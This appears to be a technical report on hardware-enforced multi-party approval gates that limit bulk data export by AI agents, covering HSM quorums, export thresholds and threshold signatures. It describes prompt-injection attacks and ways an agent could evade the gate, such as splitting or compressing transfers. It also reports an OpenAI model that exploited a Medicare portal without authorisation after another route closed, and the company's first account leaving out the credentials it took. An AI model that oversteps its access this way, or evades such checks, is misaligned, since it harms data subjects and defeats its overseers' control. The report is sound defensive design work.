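# Hardware-enforced multi-party approval for bulk data export by AI agents

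## What an export gate is and what it must guarantee

An export gate is a safeguard that blocks a large transfer of data out of an organisation until several named people have approved it. In the hardware-enforced version, a physical device checks the approvals and blocks the transfer until they are complete, so control of the organisation's ordinary software should not be enough to release the data. The gate applies to bulk exports by AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as database queries, file transfers and web requests. Bulk exports are transfers out of a protected boundary that exceed a set limit on data volume, number of records or number of people, counted over a stated period.

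Approval should come before a bulk export because the transfer can finish before a security team has time to open an alert, and no organisation can recall a copy from someone else's disk. A one-gigabit-per-second link carries eight gigabytes in about 64 seconds.

### How an agent moves data

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and the values to run it with. A program around the model reads the message, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for these messages. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) points out that MCP has no built-in check of who is calling or what the caller may do. Whoever deploys the agent has to add those checks.

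Most useful tools also need a credential, such as a password, token or key, that a database or server accepts as proof of permission. The server checks only the credential, not the reason for the request, so the agent can do whatever its credentials allow. It can often do more because, according to Sambrook and Sovio, keys are usually kept in plain files or in the memory of the agent's environment, where any tool the agent calls can read them.

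A tool call can move far more data than it contains. An instruction to copy a table to an outside address takes one line, and the records then bypass the model on their way to the destination, so the model's text doesn't show how much data moved. Reading data can also send it outside. When an outside company hosts the model, every record the agent reads goes to that company's servers as part of the model's input. An organisation therefore has to decide which systems are inside its boundary and which are outside, even though staff use them daily. The enforcement point, the component that physically or logically allows or blocks a transfer, belongs on that boundary.

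### Keys, signatures, hashes, hardware modules and quorums

An encryption key is a long secret number. Encryption combines the key with data to produce scrambled output that nobody can read without the matching key. Once an organisation has encrypted eight gigabytes of records, it can control who reads them by controlling who can use the key, which is only a few dozen bytes long.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys: a private key that the signer keeps and a public key that the signer hands out. The signature depends on both the private key and the exact message, so changing one character of the message makes the signature invalid. A device that checks signatures needs only the public keys, so a thief who copies them cannot forge an approval.

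A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, a changed file gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a given hash. An approver can therefore sign the 32-byte hash instead of an eight-gigabyte file, but nobody can tell what is in the file by looking at its hash.

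A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally, so outside software gets only a reference number for the key and the result of each operation. Sambrook and Sovio contrast this with software vaults, which place the key in ordinary memory when it is used, where anyone who copies that memory gets the key. An HSM prevents theft of the key but does not stop bad requests. Any request that arrives through a valid session succeeds, even if it came from a sentence that a stranger planted in an email rather than from the operator. Security engineers call such a component a confused deputy, because it misuses its own authority when it cannot check whose wishes a request reflects.

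A quorum is a rule that at least *m* of *n* named people must approve a request, written *m*-of-*n*. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker has to deceive, bribe or impersonate three people, and requests can still be approved when two approvers are away. Blocking a request takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals, which is also three here. Some HSMs can enforce a quorum before they use a key.

### Four causes of an unwanted export

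The simplest cause is an honest mistake. A doctor asks for an extract on diabetic patients, but the agent writes a faulty query that returns every patient in the database. Nobody is trying to get past the gate, so an attentive person who is clearly shown the record count will usually catch the error.

Prompt injection is harder. An attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them because it receives its orders and its reading material as one stream of text. Sambrook and Sovio tested three models prone to this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. Without added protection, the attacks succeeded in 18.1 percent of 144 trials. They also cite a real-world case in which a single email extracted private keys from OpenClaw, a widely deployed agent framework, in under five minutes. Such an attacker can influence what the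 agent requests and how it justifies the request, but cannot directly control the people or devices that approve it.

The agent may also try to export data without any outside attacker, if training has left it with a goal that its operators did not intend and the data would serve that goal. Such an agent could study the gate over many attempts, split a transfer into small pieces, or write a request that reads just like those people have approved before.

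A person may also misuse the agent. For example, an employee authorized to use it could tell it to send the patient table to a private account. The employee may know the limits, and may even be one of the approvers. If only one approval were required, that employee could approve their own export, which is the clearest reason for requiring several approvers.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

One documented incident does not fit neatly into any one of these causes. In June 2026 OpenAI was running an experimental internal model, without the full safeguards of its public products, on research questions that published statistics should have answered. One question concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to reach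 non-public data at a national health statistics institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, recounts that the agent then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes the service as a place where anyone can download aggregate figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

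OpenAI said, as IT-Online reported, that the model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files, but did not obtain individual patient or client records. In its first email to the Australian agency, on 10 September, OpenAI had reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public account of 28 September listed them among the things retrieved. The later version is more credible because it followed further review and was unfavourable to the company. OpenAI's assurance about patient records has stayed the same, though it rests largely on the company's own review of its logs. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its models had accessed government sites in ways "they were not authorised to".

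Nobody on the Australian side had noticed the breach. OpenAI found it in August, during a review it began after its models accessed the AI platform Hugging Face in a test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had described the Hugging Face incident in July. The warning reached Australia almost twelve weeks after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect it.

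No published account describes an outsider misleading the model or an employee misusing it. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". "Accidental" fits OpenAI's intentions better than the model's conduct, because the model was looking for an innocent answer and, when one route closed, found another that nobody had authorised. An agent inside a hospital could treat an export limit in the same way, as an obstacle to finishing its task.

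The incident is weaker evidence for the gate itself. The model came from outside and had no legitimate access, and the accounts describe no mass copying of records. A gate that measured data volume might have let everything through, because a stolen credential is only a few dozen bytes long. The files also left as replies to web requests, which many organisations would not think to list as an export channel.

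### One request, from start to finish

For example, a hospital group might have an agent that can read 2 million patient records of 4 kB each, 8 GB in all. For normal work, such as referral letters and test results, the agent sends up to 200 MB a day out of the hospital's network, the equivalent of 50,000 full records. A university has agreed to study the group's patients, and the agent asks to send it the whole table in one transfer, as much data as 40 days of normal traffic. Three of the group's five named approvers must agree.

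The agent requests the export by calling an export tool with the table's name and the university's address. It has no credential that opens the outgoing path. The gate compares the request with the daily limit of 200 MB and holds the request.

The next step is to create the export manifest, a fixed description of this one transfer. A component outside the agent's control copies the table to a holding area, so that the contents stop changing, and then writes the manifest, which lists the source, the fields, the record count, the size, the destination, an expiry time and the SHA-256 hash of the frozen copy. The agent must not write the manifest, because the approvers would then be judging the agent's own description of what it was trying to send.

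The five approvers then read the manifest on a trusted display, a screen whose content comes from code that the agent cannot influence. Those who agree sign it with private keys kept on their personal devices. Each signature is a bound approval, which means it is valid only for this manifest. For example, one approver may notice that the field list includes names and home addresses, which the study does not need. When the hospital removes those fields, the frozen copy and its hash change. Any signatures already given become invalid, and all five approvers must review the new manifest.

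When three signatures have arrived, the hardware enforcement point uses the five public keys it holds to confirm that three different approvers signed the same manifest. It also checks that the expiry time has not passed, then recomputes the hash of the waiting data and compares it with the hash in the manifest. If any check fails, the export path stays closed.

If every check succeeds, the enforcement point releases that copy to that address once. A second transfer of the same table next week needs new approvals. Finally, the gate records the manifest, signatures, time and outcome where the agent cannot edit them, and does the same for requests the approvers reject.

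### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument for the gate has this form:

1. The gate recognises a bulk export.
2. The gate cannot open without a quorum.
3. Data cannot leave by another path.
4. Each approval covers exactly what is sent.
5. The approvers judge well and independently.

Therefore, no bulk export happens without informed consent.

Consent here means the approvers' consent. A careful approver would also ask whether the patients have agreed to the study, but that is a separate matter.

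The first three premises together establish that every bulk export carries three signatures. The fourth ties those signatures to the data that actually leaves. The signatures amount to informed consent only if the fifth premise also holds.

The argument is valid, but each of its five premises could fail, and any one failure is enough to defeat the conclusion. The hospital's agent could send the table in 40 daily portions of 200 MB, each within the limit. An administrator with a master password could open the gate alone. The records could leave in a nightly backup to a cloud service that was never connected to the gate. Someone could replace a small approved extract with the full table just before release. Or three busy people could approve the request within a minute because they approve everything.

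Hardware helps with some of these premises far more than others. A well-built device can secure the second almost by itself, and signatures and hashes can largely secure the fourth. The first depends on where the hospital sets its limits and how it counts, and the third depends on every other cable, account and service the hospital has. No device can make people read carefully. Spending more on tamper-proof equipment therefore adds little once the second premise is secure.

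### What exists and what remains a proposal

HSMs have been commercial products for years, as have smaller relatives such as the trusted platform module, a security chip found in many computers. Approval steps for agents are also commercially available as software. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, describes several in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. In one, a workflow issues a token and pauses, an approval application shows the proposed action to a reviewer, and the workflow resumes when the application returns the token with an approval. If nobody answers in time, the usual fallback is to block the action. For high-risk operations, which AWS says include external communications, a customer can require more than one reviewer. AWS also warns against sending every action to a person, because tired reviewers produce "rubber-stamp approvals".

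Software enforces all of this. In the token method, the approval application holds the credentials that restart the workflow, and the reviewer only presses a button. An intruder who took over the application could report an approval that no reviewer had given. Preventing this is the main reason for putting the check into hardware.

Sambrook and Sovio's research prototype does part of what an export gate must do. It lets an agent request digital signatures from a hardware keystore, but an operator can first register the hash of the intended document through a channel the agent cannot access. The prototype then rejects any request to sign a document with a different hash. If no hash is registered, it asks a person to approve the request and refuses if they do not respond. With every layer switched on, the attack success rate in their AgentDojo trials fell from 18.1 percent to zero. One layer,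 a second language model that judged whether each request matched the user's intent, performed badly on its own. It approved a substitute document in all 60 trials when the file had a plausible name. Sambrook and Sovio therefore base their guarantee on the hash check and human approval.

The hash method suits the hospital's request because the table exists before the agent asks to send it. When the agent compiles the extract itself, the method is unsuitable, and the approvers can only judge the finished file.

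The prototype signs documents rather than controlling the release of data, and it asks one operator for approval, whereas an export gate needs a quorum. Neither the prototype nor AWS's guidance establishes whether a vendor already sells a product that combines hardware, quorum and export control for agents. The prototype's hardware protects the key, but ordinary programs on the host computer compare the hashes and collect the operator's answer. Sambrook and Sovio exclude attackers who control that computer's operating system. An export gate that has to withstand such an attacker must verify the approvals inside the device.

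## What counts as a bulk export

The gate holds back only the transfers it classifies as bulk, and that classification depends on what it counts and over what period. The hospital in the earlier example set a limit of 200 MB per day, which is easy to enforce but also easy to get round.

### Units of volume

Bytes are the simplest unit. A device on the network can count them without understanding the content, so they are the only unit that works on a file nobody can open. But a file's size is a poor guide to how many people it covers. A full patient record in the hospital's table takes 4 kB, while a name and a diagnosis code fit in about 40 bytes. A list of all 2 million patients with one diagnosis each would take 80 MB, and the agent could send it in a single day using less than half of its allowance. The same limit would hold up one patient's CT scan of several hundred megabytes.

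Counting records treats long and short rows alike, but the gate has to parse the file's format, and the table's designer decides what counts as a record. A week of heart monitoring can fill thousands of rows about one patient. An agent could paste a thousand patients' records into one long text field, and a gate that counts rows would count them as a single row.

Counting distinct people comes closer to measuring what the hospital worries about, but it requires an identifier, such as a patient number, in every row. The count gives an appointment time and a full psychiatric history the same weight, and it is useless for data that isn't about people, such as source code. Splitting an export by column also defeats it. If the agent sends the names of 30,000 patients on Monday and their diagnoses on Tuesday, the second transfer adds no new people to the count. The gate has to keep a separate count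 for each category of data to catch this.

Sensitivity weighting combines those separate counts. It divides the number of people whose data in each category has left by that category's limit, then adds the results. The gate holds a transfer when the total reaches 1. With limits of 100 genomes and 10,000 health records, a transfer of 50 genomes and 6,000 health records scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the gate holds it even though neither part exceeds its own limit. Somebody has to choose the limits and label every field, and a wrong label makes the score wrong.

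### The US Justice Department's thresholds

The US Justice Department had to settle the same questions when it wrote its rule on bulk sensitive personal data (28 CFR Part 202), published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). The rule prohibits or restricts certain commercial dealings, such as data sales and supplier contracts, that give countries including China, Russia and Iran, or people and companies tied to them, access to Americans' data. It does not regulate AI agents or cover a US hospital that sends records to a US university, but its numerical thresholds are still useful as a worked definition of "bulk".

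| Category | Bulk means data on more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Three other kinds of molecular data (epigenomic, proteomic, transcriptomic) | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
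| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

The count includes all dealings between the same two parties over the preceding 12 months. If a dataset mixes categories, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Anonymised and encrypted data count in full.

The rule is still in force. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, listed Part 202 in July 2026, and the Justice Department's *Data Security* page lists one correcting amendment, from April 2025. According to the law firm Paul Hastings' *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule*, the programme has been fully in effect since October 2025. The hospital's 200 MB limit is loose by the rule's measure, since it allows an export of up to 50,000 full health records, five times the rule's threshold for a whole year.

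The Department didn't derive these thresholds from measured harm. It asked the public for evidence twice and followed up individually with those who had commented on the thresholds, but received nothing that favoured one number over another. It concluded that it could justify them only to the nearest order of magnitude. A hospital probably can't derive a more precise threshold from first principles, though it does have logs of its own traffic.

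Examples in the Federal Register text show how hard it is to label data. A list of home addresses alone is not covered, but the same list is covered if the seller describes it as the addresses of active-duty military officers in a named county, because the description links each address to something sensitive. A gate that inspected only the addresses would treat both lists the same.

The counting method also has a gap. It adds up only the dealings between one pair of parties, so 50 American companies could each sell 99 genomes to the same foreign buyer. The buyer would have nearly 5,000, and no seller would have reached the threshold. The Department gave this example as a reason not to raise the thresholds.

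### Limits over time

The weakest kind of limit looks at each transfer alone. If *b* is the size of a transfer and *L* is the limit, the gate holds the transfer when

*b* > *L*

With *L* at 200 MB, an agent could cut the 8 GB table into 40 pieces and send them all in one afternoon.

The hospital's daily limit is better because it adds transfers together. If the count restarts at midnight, however, the agent can send 200 MB just before and 200 MB just after. A sliding window prevents this. For every request, the gate adds up everything sent in the last *W* hours, including the transfer now waiting, and holds that transfer when

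Σ *b* (last *W* hours) > *L*

The agent then can't send more than 200 MB in any 24-hour period without approval. But transfers drop out of the sum after 24 hours, so the agent can send another 200 MB every day indefinitely. At that rate, it could export the whole 8,000 MB table in 40 days without the approvers ever receiving a request. If it sent only 100 MB of the table a day, leaving the rest of the limit for its normal work, it would finish in 80 days.

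A cumulative budget has no expiry. The gate adds up every unapproved transfer since the budget began and holds the next one when

Σ *b* (all transfers so far) > *B*

The budget *B* is the most data that can leave before people have to review exports. A budget measured in bytes is unworkable for the hospital, since ordinary letters and test results could use up 1 GB in five days.

Budgets work better when they apply to particular pieces of data. *PlanTwin* (2026) presents middleware that gives a cloud-hosted planning model abstract descriptions of local objects and caps how much it may disclose about each one. In a run of 58 tasks, the disclosures used up the budgets and the caps held, while the average plan quality score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. Scores on coding tasks fell much more, from 0.753 to 0.520, because those tasks kept returning to the same objects. An export gate can reduce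 this loss of quality by letting an agent that has used up its budget ask the approvers for more.

### A running count of patients

For the hospital, the useful cumulative count is of distinct patients. If *P*₁ is the set of patients in the first transfer, *P*₂ the set in the second, and so on, the count is the size of their union:

*D* = |*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₖ|

Each patient counts once, however many letters the agent sends about them. Suppose normal work concerns about 25,000 different patients in any 30 days. The hospital could set a limit of 40,000 different patients in 30 days, counted across all the agent's sessions. (A session is one run of the agent, from its first instruction to its last.) The first 200 MB portion of the table contains 50,000 patients, so the gate holds it on the first day. Sending the whole table within the new limit would take the agent 50 periods of 30 days,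 about four years, and it could do no other work that involved different patients during that time.

To keep this count, the gate has to record which patients have already been in a transfer. One bit per patient is enough for one day, or 250 kB for 2 million patients. Thirty daily lists take 7.5 MB, or about 53 MB with seven categories of data, so storage is not an obstacle. Protecting the lists takes more care. They have to survive a restart and be inaccessible to the agent. The gate must also detect if an old copy replaces the current one, because restoring last week's lists would erase a week of counting. It also has to add a transfer's patients to the count before releasing the transfer. Otherwise, two simultaneous transfers could each pass the check but together exceed the limit.

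Counting per session fails because an organisation can run many sessions at once. If each may send 40,000 patients' records, 50 sessions can send the whole table within an hour without any of them reaching its limit. Counting per agent has the same problem, since 50 agents can also send the whole table. The Justice Department's count has this gap too, with sellers in place of agents. The main count should therefore cover the whole patient table and include every agent that can read it. The hospital can add separate counts for each agent and each destination to help find the source of unusual traffic, but these can't replace the shared count.

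### Hard cases

A 32-byte password would fall below any practical limit on volume, as the credentials from the Medicare portal would have. It would also fall below the legal thresholds, since a username linked to its password is only one person's data and the threshold is 100,000 people. A gate could hold any transfer that contains a password from a list of known secrets, but an agent can disguise 32 bytes in many ways. It is safer to keep passwords where the agent cannot read them.

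Whether a summary of a million records counts as a bulk export depends on what remains in it. An average age is a few bytes long and reveals almost nothing about anyone. A table with one 30-byte line per patient is also a summary, but it comes to 30 MB, which a byte limit would let through and a count of people would catch. Free text is harder to judge. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model shorten its own answers, then compressed them to about 3 percent of their original size. At that ratio, 4 GB of notes on a million patients would shrink to 120 MB, although clinical notes may not compress as well as model-written text. If the summary names patients but omits their patient numbers, the gate may fail to count them.

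Compression weakens a byte limit without defeating it. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the common program gzip reduces most text to about a third of its size. At that ratio, the hospital's table could leave in 14 days instead of 40. Compression based on language models reduces text such as Wikipedia to closer to a tenth of its size. If patient records compressed equally well, the table could leave in four days.

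The gate should count records and people before anyone compresses or encrypts the data, because encryption hides both while leaving the size roughly unchanged. If an archive arrives already encrypted, the gate can only use the largest number of people it could describe. At 40 bytes per patient, a 10 MB archive could describe 250,000 people, so the gate should treat it as a bulk export.

A model trained on the patient table may reproduce parts of it. Its file size depends mainly on the model's design, so a byte limit would stop a large model and pass a small one trained on the same patients. The file has no rows, so a gate can't count the people in it. The Justice Department looked instead at what the model was trained on. In one Federal Register example, a company trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells access to customers that include its parent company in a country of concern. If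 the company knows or should know that the chatbot can reveal that data, the sale is prohibited, even though the company transfers no data file. A gate can similarly count everyone in the training data when the model is exported, but it would need a reliable record of what each model was trained on.

Copying the table between two of the hospital's accounts is not an export if both are inside the boundary, whatever the table's size. Under the US rule, a company's foreign branch is part of the same company, so sending a copy there is not a covered transfer. The rule does apply if the branch then lets employees who live in a country of concern read the data. The hospital should likewise draw its boundary by who can read the copy. If an outside contractor has access to one of the hospital's accounts, that account is outside the boundary, and a copy into it should count as an export.

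Byte counts are least informative when the export is a long series of query answers. Each yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and about 21 answers can single out one patient among 2 million. A yes or no on HIV status for every patient, listed in order of patient number, takes 250 kB, or 1/800 of the daily limit.

If each question names a patient, a running count of people will catch the series, but questions about groups can get past that count. An agent could ask how many patients on a ward have HIV, then ask again leaving out everyone born on a particular date. If the answers are four and three, and only one patient has that birthday, the agent has learned that patient's status from two harmless-looking totals. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Agents Under Attack* that conventional database access controls may miss leakage that builds up this way. Catching it requires a mechanism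 separate from a volume limit, one that checks how the answers combine.

The evidence on how leakage grows during a long exchange is mixed. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 runs of multi-agent systems. Average cumulative disclosure rose from 0.020 after the first turn to 0.321 after the twentieth, but about 60 percent of first-time disclosures came between the first turn and the third, and the study found no sign of sustained accumulation. Leakage slowed but did not stop, with 69 of the 311 first-time disclosures coming in the last ten turns. A limit on session length would come too late to prevent most of the leakage. These figures are also weak evidence about an agent that is deliberately working through a table.

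### Harms that depend on volume

A volume limit is a reasonable safeguard against harms that grow with the number of people affected, such as the sale of a copy of the database or identity fraud, where each additional record gives a criminal another person to impersonate. Some harms to a whole population start well before the whole table has been exported, because a sample can support conclusions about everyone else. The Justice Department noted that such a sample need not exceed 10 percent of the population. For the hospital, that would be 200,000 patients, whose full records could be exported in four days at 200 MB a day.

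Other harms depend little on volume. One politician's diagnosis can be enough for blackmail, one password can open a database, and a secret formula may fit on a page. Lowering the limit does not help, because any limit that permits ordinary letters also permits a single sentence. The US rule partly addresses this with a second category, government-related data, which it covers "regardless of volume" and which includes precise locations within listed areas such as military bases. The hospital could likewise name certain patients and fields that always need approval, though the gate would still have to recognise them in whatever form the agent sent them.

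The first premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. The gate can detect an export of many people's data if it counts people across all agents and can read the exported data.

### Choosing the limit

A lower limit reduces how much can leave unreviewed and increases the number of requests. The first quantity is easy to calculate. With a limit of *L* people in any window of *W* days, the number who can leave without approval over *T* days is roughly

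*U* = *L* × *T* / *W*

A limit of 40,000 patients in 30 days would let an agent export about half a million patients' records in a year without approval, or a quarter of the table. Cutting the limit to 20,000 would halve that figure, but normal work already involves 25,000 patients in 30 days, so ordinary letters would need approval every month. A second limit over a longer window works better. If normal work involves 120,000 different patients over a year, a further limit of 150,000 in any 12 months would rarely trigger an approval request, and an agent would need about 13 years to export the whole table without approval.

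The hospital has to get the number of requests from its own records. It can test several possible limits against last year's transfers and count how many each would have stopped. Every request takes staff time, and too many encourage the rubber-stamp approvals that AWS warns about. One commenter quoted in the Federal Register text made a similar complaint about the 12-month count, under which two transactions a month, each with financial data on 450 people, add up to 10,800 people in a year and exceed the threshold of 10,000. The Department kept the threshold, arguing that it had to consider what a foreign government could collect from all sellers together. For the hospital, the same reasoning means judging a limit by what all its agents could send in total.

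The hospital can also improve the trade-off by setting a different limit for each destination. A clinic that receives referrals every day may need a limit of thousands of patients, while an address that has never received anything could have a limit of ten. The university's request for the full table would then go straight to the approvers, as would a request for only 500 patients, without adding approval requests for the daily letters. The hospital still needs the shared count, because otherwise an agent could send ten patients' records to each of 200,000 new addresses.

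## Keys that need several people

The second premise is that the gate cannot open without a quorum. The hospital can enforce this by making every bulk export require an operation with one secret key. A device holds the key and performs the operation only after three of the five approvers have taken part. The security depends on how well the device protects the key and on exactly what the approvers authorise.

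### What an HSM protects

An HSM best protects keys from theft when it generated them itself, as Sambrook and Sovio point out. If the hospital imports a key that was once stored on a disk, an old copy may still exist.

Buyers often judge an HSM by its certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved the standard, which has four levels, in 2019. Accredited laboratories test each product, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issue the certificate.

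| Level | Physical protection | Who can operate the module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | No proof of identity required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Anyone who proves they hold a role |
| 3 | A strong casing, and erasure of unprotected keys when someone opens a cover | A named individual who proves their identity |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any side, and a response to abnormal voltage or temperature | A named individual who proves their identity in more than one way |

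A certificate applies to particular versions of the hardware and firmware, set up as the manufacturer's published security policy describes. The laboratory checks that the module runs its algorithms correctly, authenticates its operators and protects its keys. It does not examine the server that sends the requests, and no level requires several people to approve the use of a key. The hospital could give an agent the password to a Level 4 device, and the agent could use every key the password opens. NIST planned to move all certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to its historical list in September 2026, so a product that cites only that standard may no longer have an active certificate.

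### Splitting a login secret

The oldest way to require several people is to split a secret into pieces. Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* describes Luna HSMs in which each role has a login secret that the hospital can split across up to 16 USB keys. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three of the five holders plug their keys one after another into the Luna PED, a hand-held PIN entry device with its own connection to the HSM. Each holder also types a PIN if they set one. Nobody can present the same key twice. The three pieces combine into the original secret, and the HSM grants access to the role. Nobody enters the secret or the PINs on a computer keyboard, so a keylogger on the server can't capture them.

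Thales has given two accounts of where the pieces are combined. Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, from the documentation for release 7.3, says the PED combines them and the HSM receives only the rebuilt secret. The newer page says the HSM's firmware combines the pieces, although it also says the PED enforces the quorum. The difference matters to a buyer because, if the PED rebuilds the secret, anyone who tampers with the PED and captures the result may be able to log in alone.

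A larger problem for an export gate is that the three holders approve a login rather than each export. With an optional Thales setting called activation, the HSM caches the secret after the quorum logs in once, and applications can then use the keys with an ordinary password until the HSM restarts or loses power. Another setting preserves the login through a power cut of up to two hours. The holders might meet after a maintenance restart and not again for months, while an agent with the password uses the keys every day.

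Without activation, the hospital could call the holders together for every export and log out afterwards, but any request that arrived while the session was open would succeed, including an unapproved one from the agent. The split secret is better suited to rare administrative work, such as changing the HSM's policies, done while the holders watch in person.

### Signing a request token

AWS CloudHSM, which rents out HSMs in Amazon's data centres, asks for signatures instead of pieces of a secret. Each approver has a private key, and the HSM stores the matching public keys. AWS illustrates the procedure with an older command-line tool and the creation of a user account:

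1. The requester asks the HSM for a token. The token in the example lists an identifier, the class of operation, the HSM, the key's reference number and the requester's name.
2. The requester passes the token to the approvers, who sign its hash with their private keys on their own computers.
3. The requester collects the signatures in a file and submits them.
4. The HSM checks the signatures and marks the token as approved.
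5. The requester performs one operation, and the token becomes invalid. It also becomes invalid if the requester logs out first.

The requester in the example signs their own token, and the HSM counts that signature, so a quorum of two needs only one other person. The token also shows a validity time of several minutes, but this is only the minimum time the HSM will keep the token, and the requester can still use it afterwards. If an export gate's tokens are supposed to expire, the gate has to enforce that separately.

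A quorum can also cover the use of a key. AWS's list of operations that can require one includes signing with a key, sharing it, changing its attributes, and wrapping and unwrapping it, but not decrypting with it. Wrapping encrypts a key under another key so that it can safely leave the device. According to AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI*, the customer sets the quorum when the HSM generates, imports or unwraps the key, and the quorum can't exceed the number of users who share the key. For a quorum of three, the hospital would therefore have to share the key with at least three users, or with all five approvers if any three of them should be able to approve.

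The token authorises less than a login session does, but the requester could still swap the data after approval. In AWS's *Generate a signature with the ECDSA mechanism in CloudHSM CLI*, the signing command takes the approved token and the data as separate inputs, and no field in the example token describes the data. The approvers therefore appear to authorise one use of one key, while the requester chooses what to sign. A requester could show the approvers an extract on 500 patients, collect three signatures, and use the token to sign the release of the whole table.

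Securosys, a Swiss HSM manufacturer, closes this gap by including the data in what the approvers sign. In an example from Securosys' *Sign with an SKA Key*, an application submits a payload, and each approver receives a block of data to sign that contains the key's name and the payload. A program called a broker collects the approvals and forwards them to the HSM. According to Securosys' *Transaction Security Broker*, the HSM checks the approvals against the key's rules and the payload before it signs. Someone who took over the broker could delay or drop a request but couldn't reuse its approvals for a different payload. This account comes from the manufacturer, not from an independent test.

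### Threshold signatures

In all of these products, one HSM contains the complete key. A threshold signature removes that single point of failure because the approvers produce one signature from separate shares of the key and never assemble the key itself. The Internet Research Task Force specified one such scheme, FROST, in RFC 9591 in 2024.

The shares come from a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a quorum of *m*, take a polynomial with random coefficients whose value at zero is the private key *s*:

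*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₘ₋₁*x*ᵐ⁻¹ (mod *q*)

Here *q* is a large prime number, and "mod *q*" means that only the remainder after division by *q* counts. Holder *i* receives the share *s*ᵢ = *f*(*i*). Any *m* points fix the polynomial, so *m* holders have enough information to compute the key as a weighted sum of their shares:

*s* = Σ λᵢ*s*ᵢ (mod *q*), where λᵢ = Π *j*/(*j* − *i*) over the other signers *j*

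With fewer than *m* shares, every possible key remains equally likely.

As a small 2-of-3 example, let *q* = 11, *s* = 7 and *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The three shares are the remainders of 10, 13 and 16 after division by 11, which are 10, 2 and 5. For holders 1 and 2, the weights are 2/(2 − 1) = 2 and 1/(1 − 2) = −1. The weighted sum is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7, the key. Holder 1 alone has only one point on a straight line, and each of the 11 possible keys has a line through that point, so holder 1 cannot rule out any of them.

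FROST never carries out that sum. It produces Schnorr signatures, in which a single signer would compute

*z* = *k* + *c* × *s* (mod *q*)

The number *k* is random and fresh for every signature, and *c* is a hash that depends on the message. Since the key enters only through multiplication and addition, each holder can compute a part of the answer from their own share:

*z*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ + *c* × λᵢ × *s*ᵢ (mod *q*)

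Suppose *c* = 4, *k*₁ = 6 and *k*₂ = 9. Holder 1 computes 6 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11, and holder 2 computes 9 − 4 × 2 = 1. The two parts add up to 10. A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 15 would get 15 + 4 × 7 = 43, which also leaves a remainder of 10.

The real protocol takes two rounds. Each holder first publishes commitments to two fresh random numbers. After receiving the message and everyone's commitments, each holder hashes them together, derives *k*ᵢ from the hash and the two random numbers, and returns *z*ᵢ. The hash prevents an attacker from mixing partial answers from simultaneous signing sessions.

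With a threshold signature, the gate needs only one public key and checks only one signature, and a thief who steals two approvers' devices under a 3-of-5 rule can't produce a valid signature. However, RFC 9591 describes key creation by a trusted dealer, who holds the whole key while creating the shares. To have the holders create their shares jointly, the hospital needs another protocol. The finished signature also doesn't reveal which three people signed. When an approver leaves, the hospital has to issue new shares and make sure the remaining holders delete their old ones, because any three old shares can still produce a valid signature. With separate signatures, an administrator would only have to remove the departing approver's public key from a list.

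### What each approval covers

The methods differ most in how much one act of approval permits.

| Method | The quorum authorises | Could the same approval release a different file? |
|---|---|---|
| Split login secret (Thales) | A login session | Yes, any number until the session ends |
| Signed token (AWS) | One operation with one key | Yes, one, if the requester switches the data |
| Signed payload (Securosys) | One payload | No |
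| Threshold signature (FROST) | One message | No |

Only the last two authorise one particular export, and only if the payload or message is the export manifest, including the hash of the frozen data. If the approvers sign the sentence "release the diabetes extract", their approval could apply to many files, however secure the device is. Separate signatures over the manifest are probably better for the hospital, since it has only five approvers and will want to know later who agreed. A threshold signature makes more sense where the enforcement point can check only one signature, or where the organisation doesn't want a complete key to exist anywhere.

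### Locking the data before it leaves

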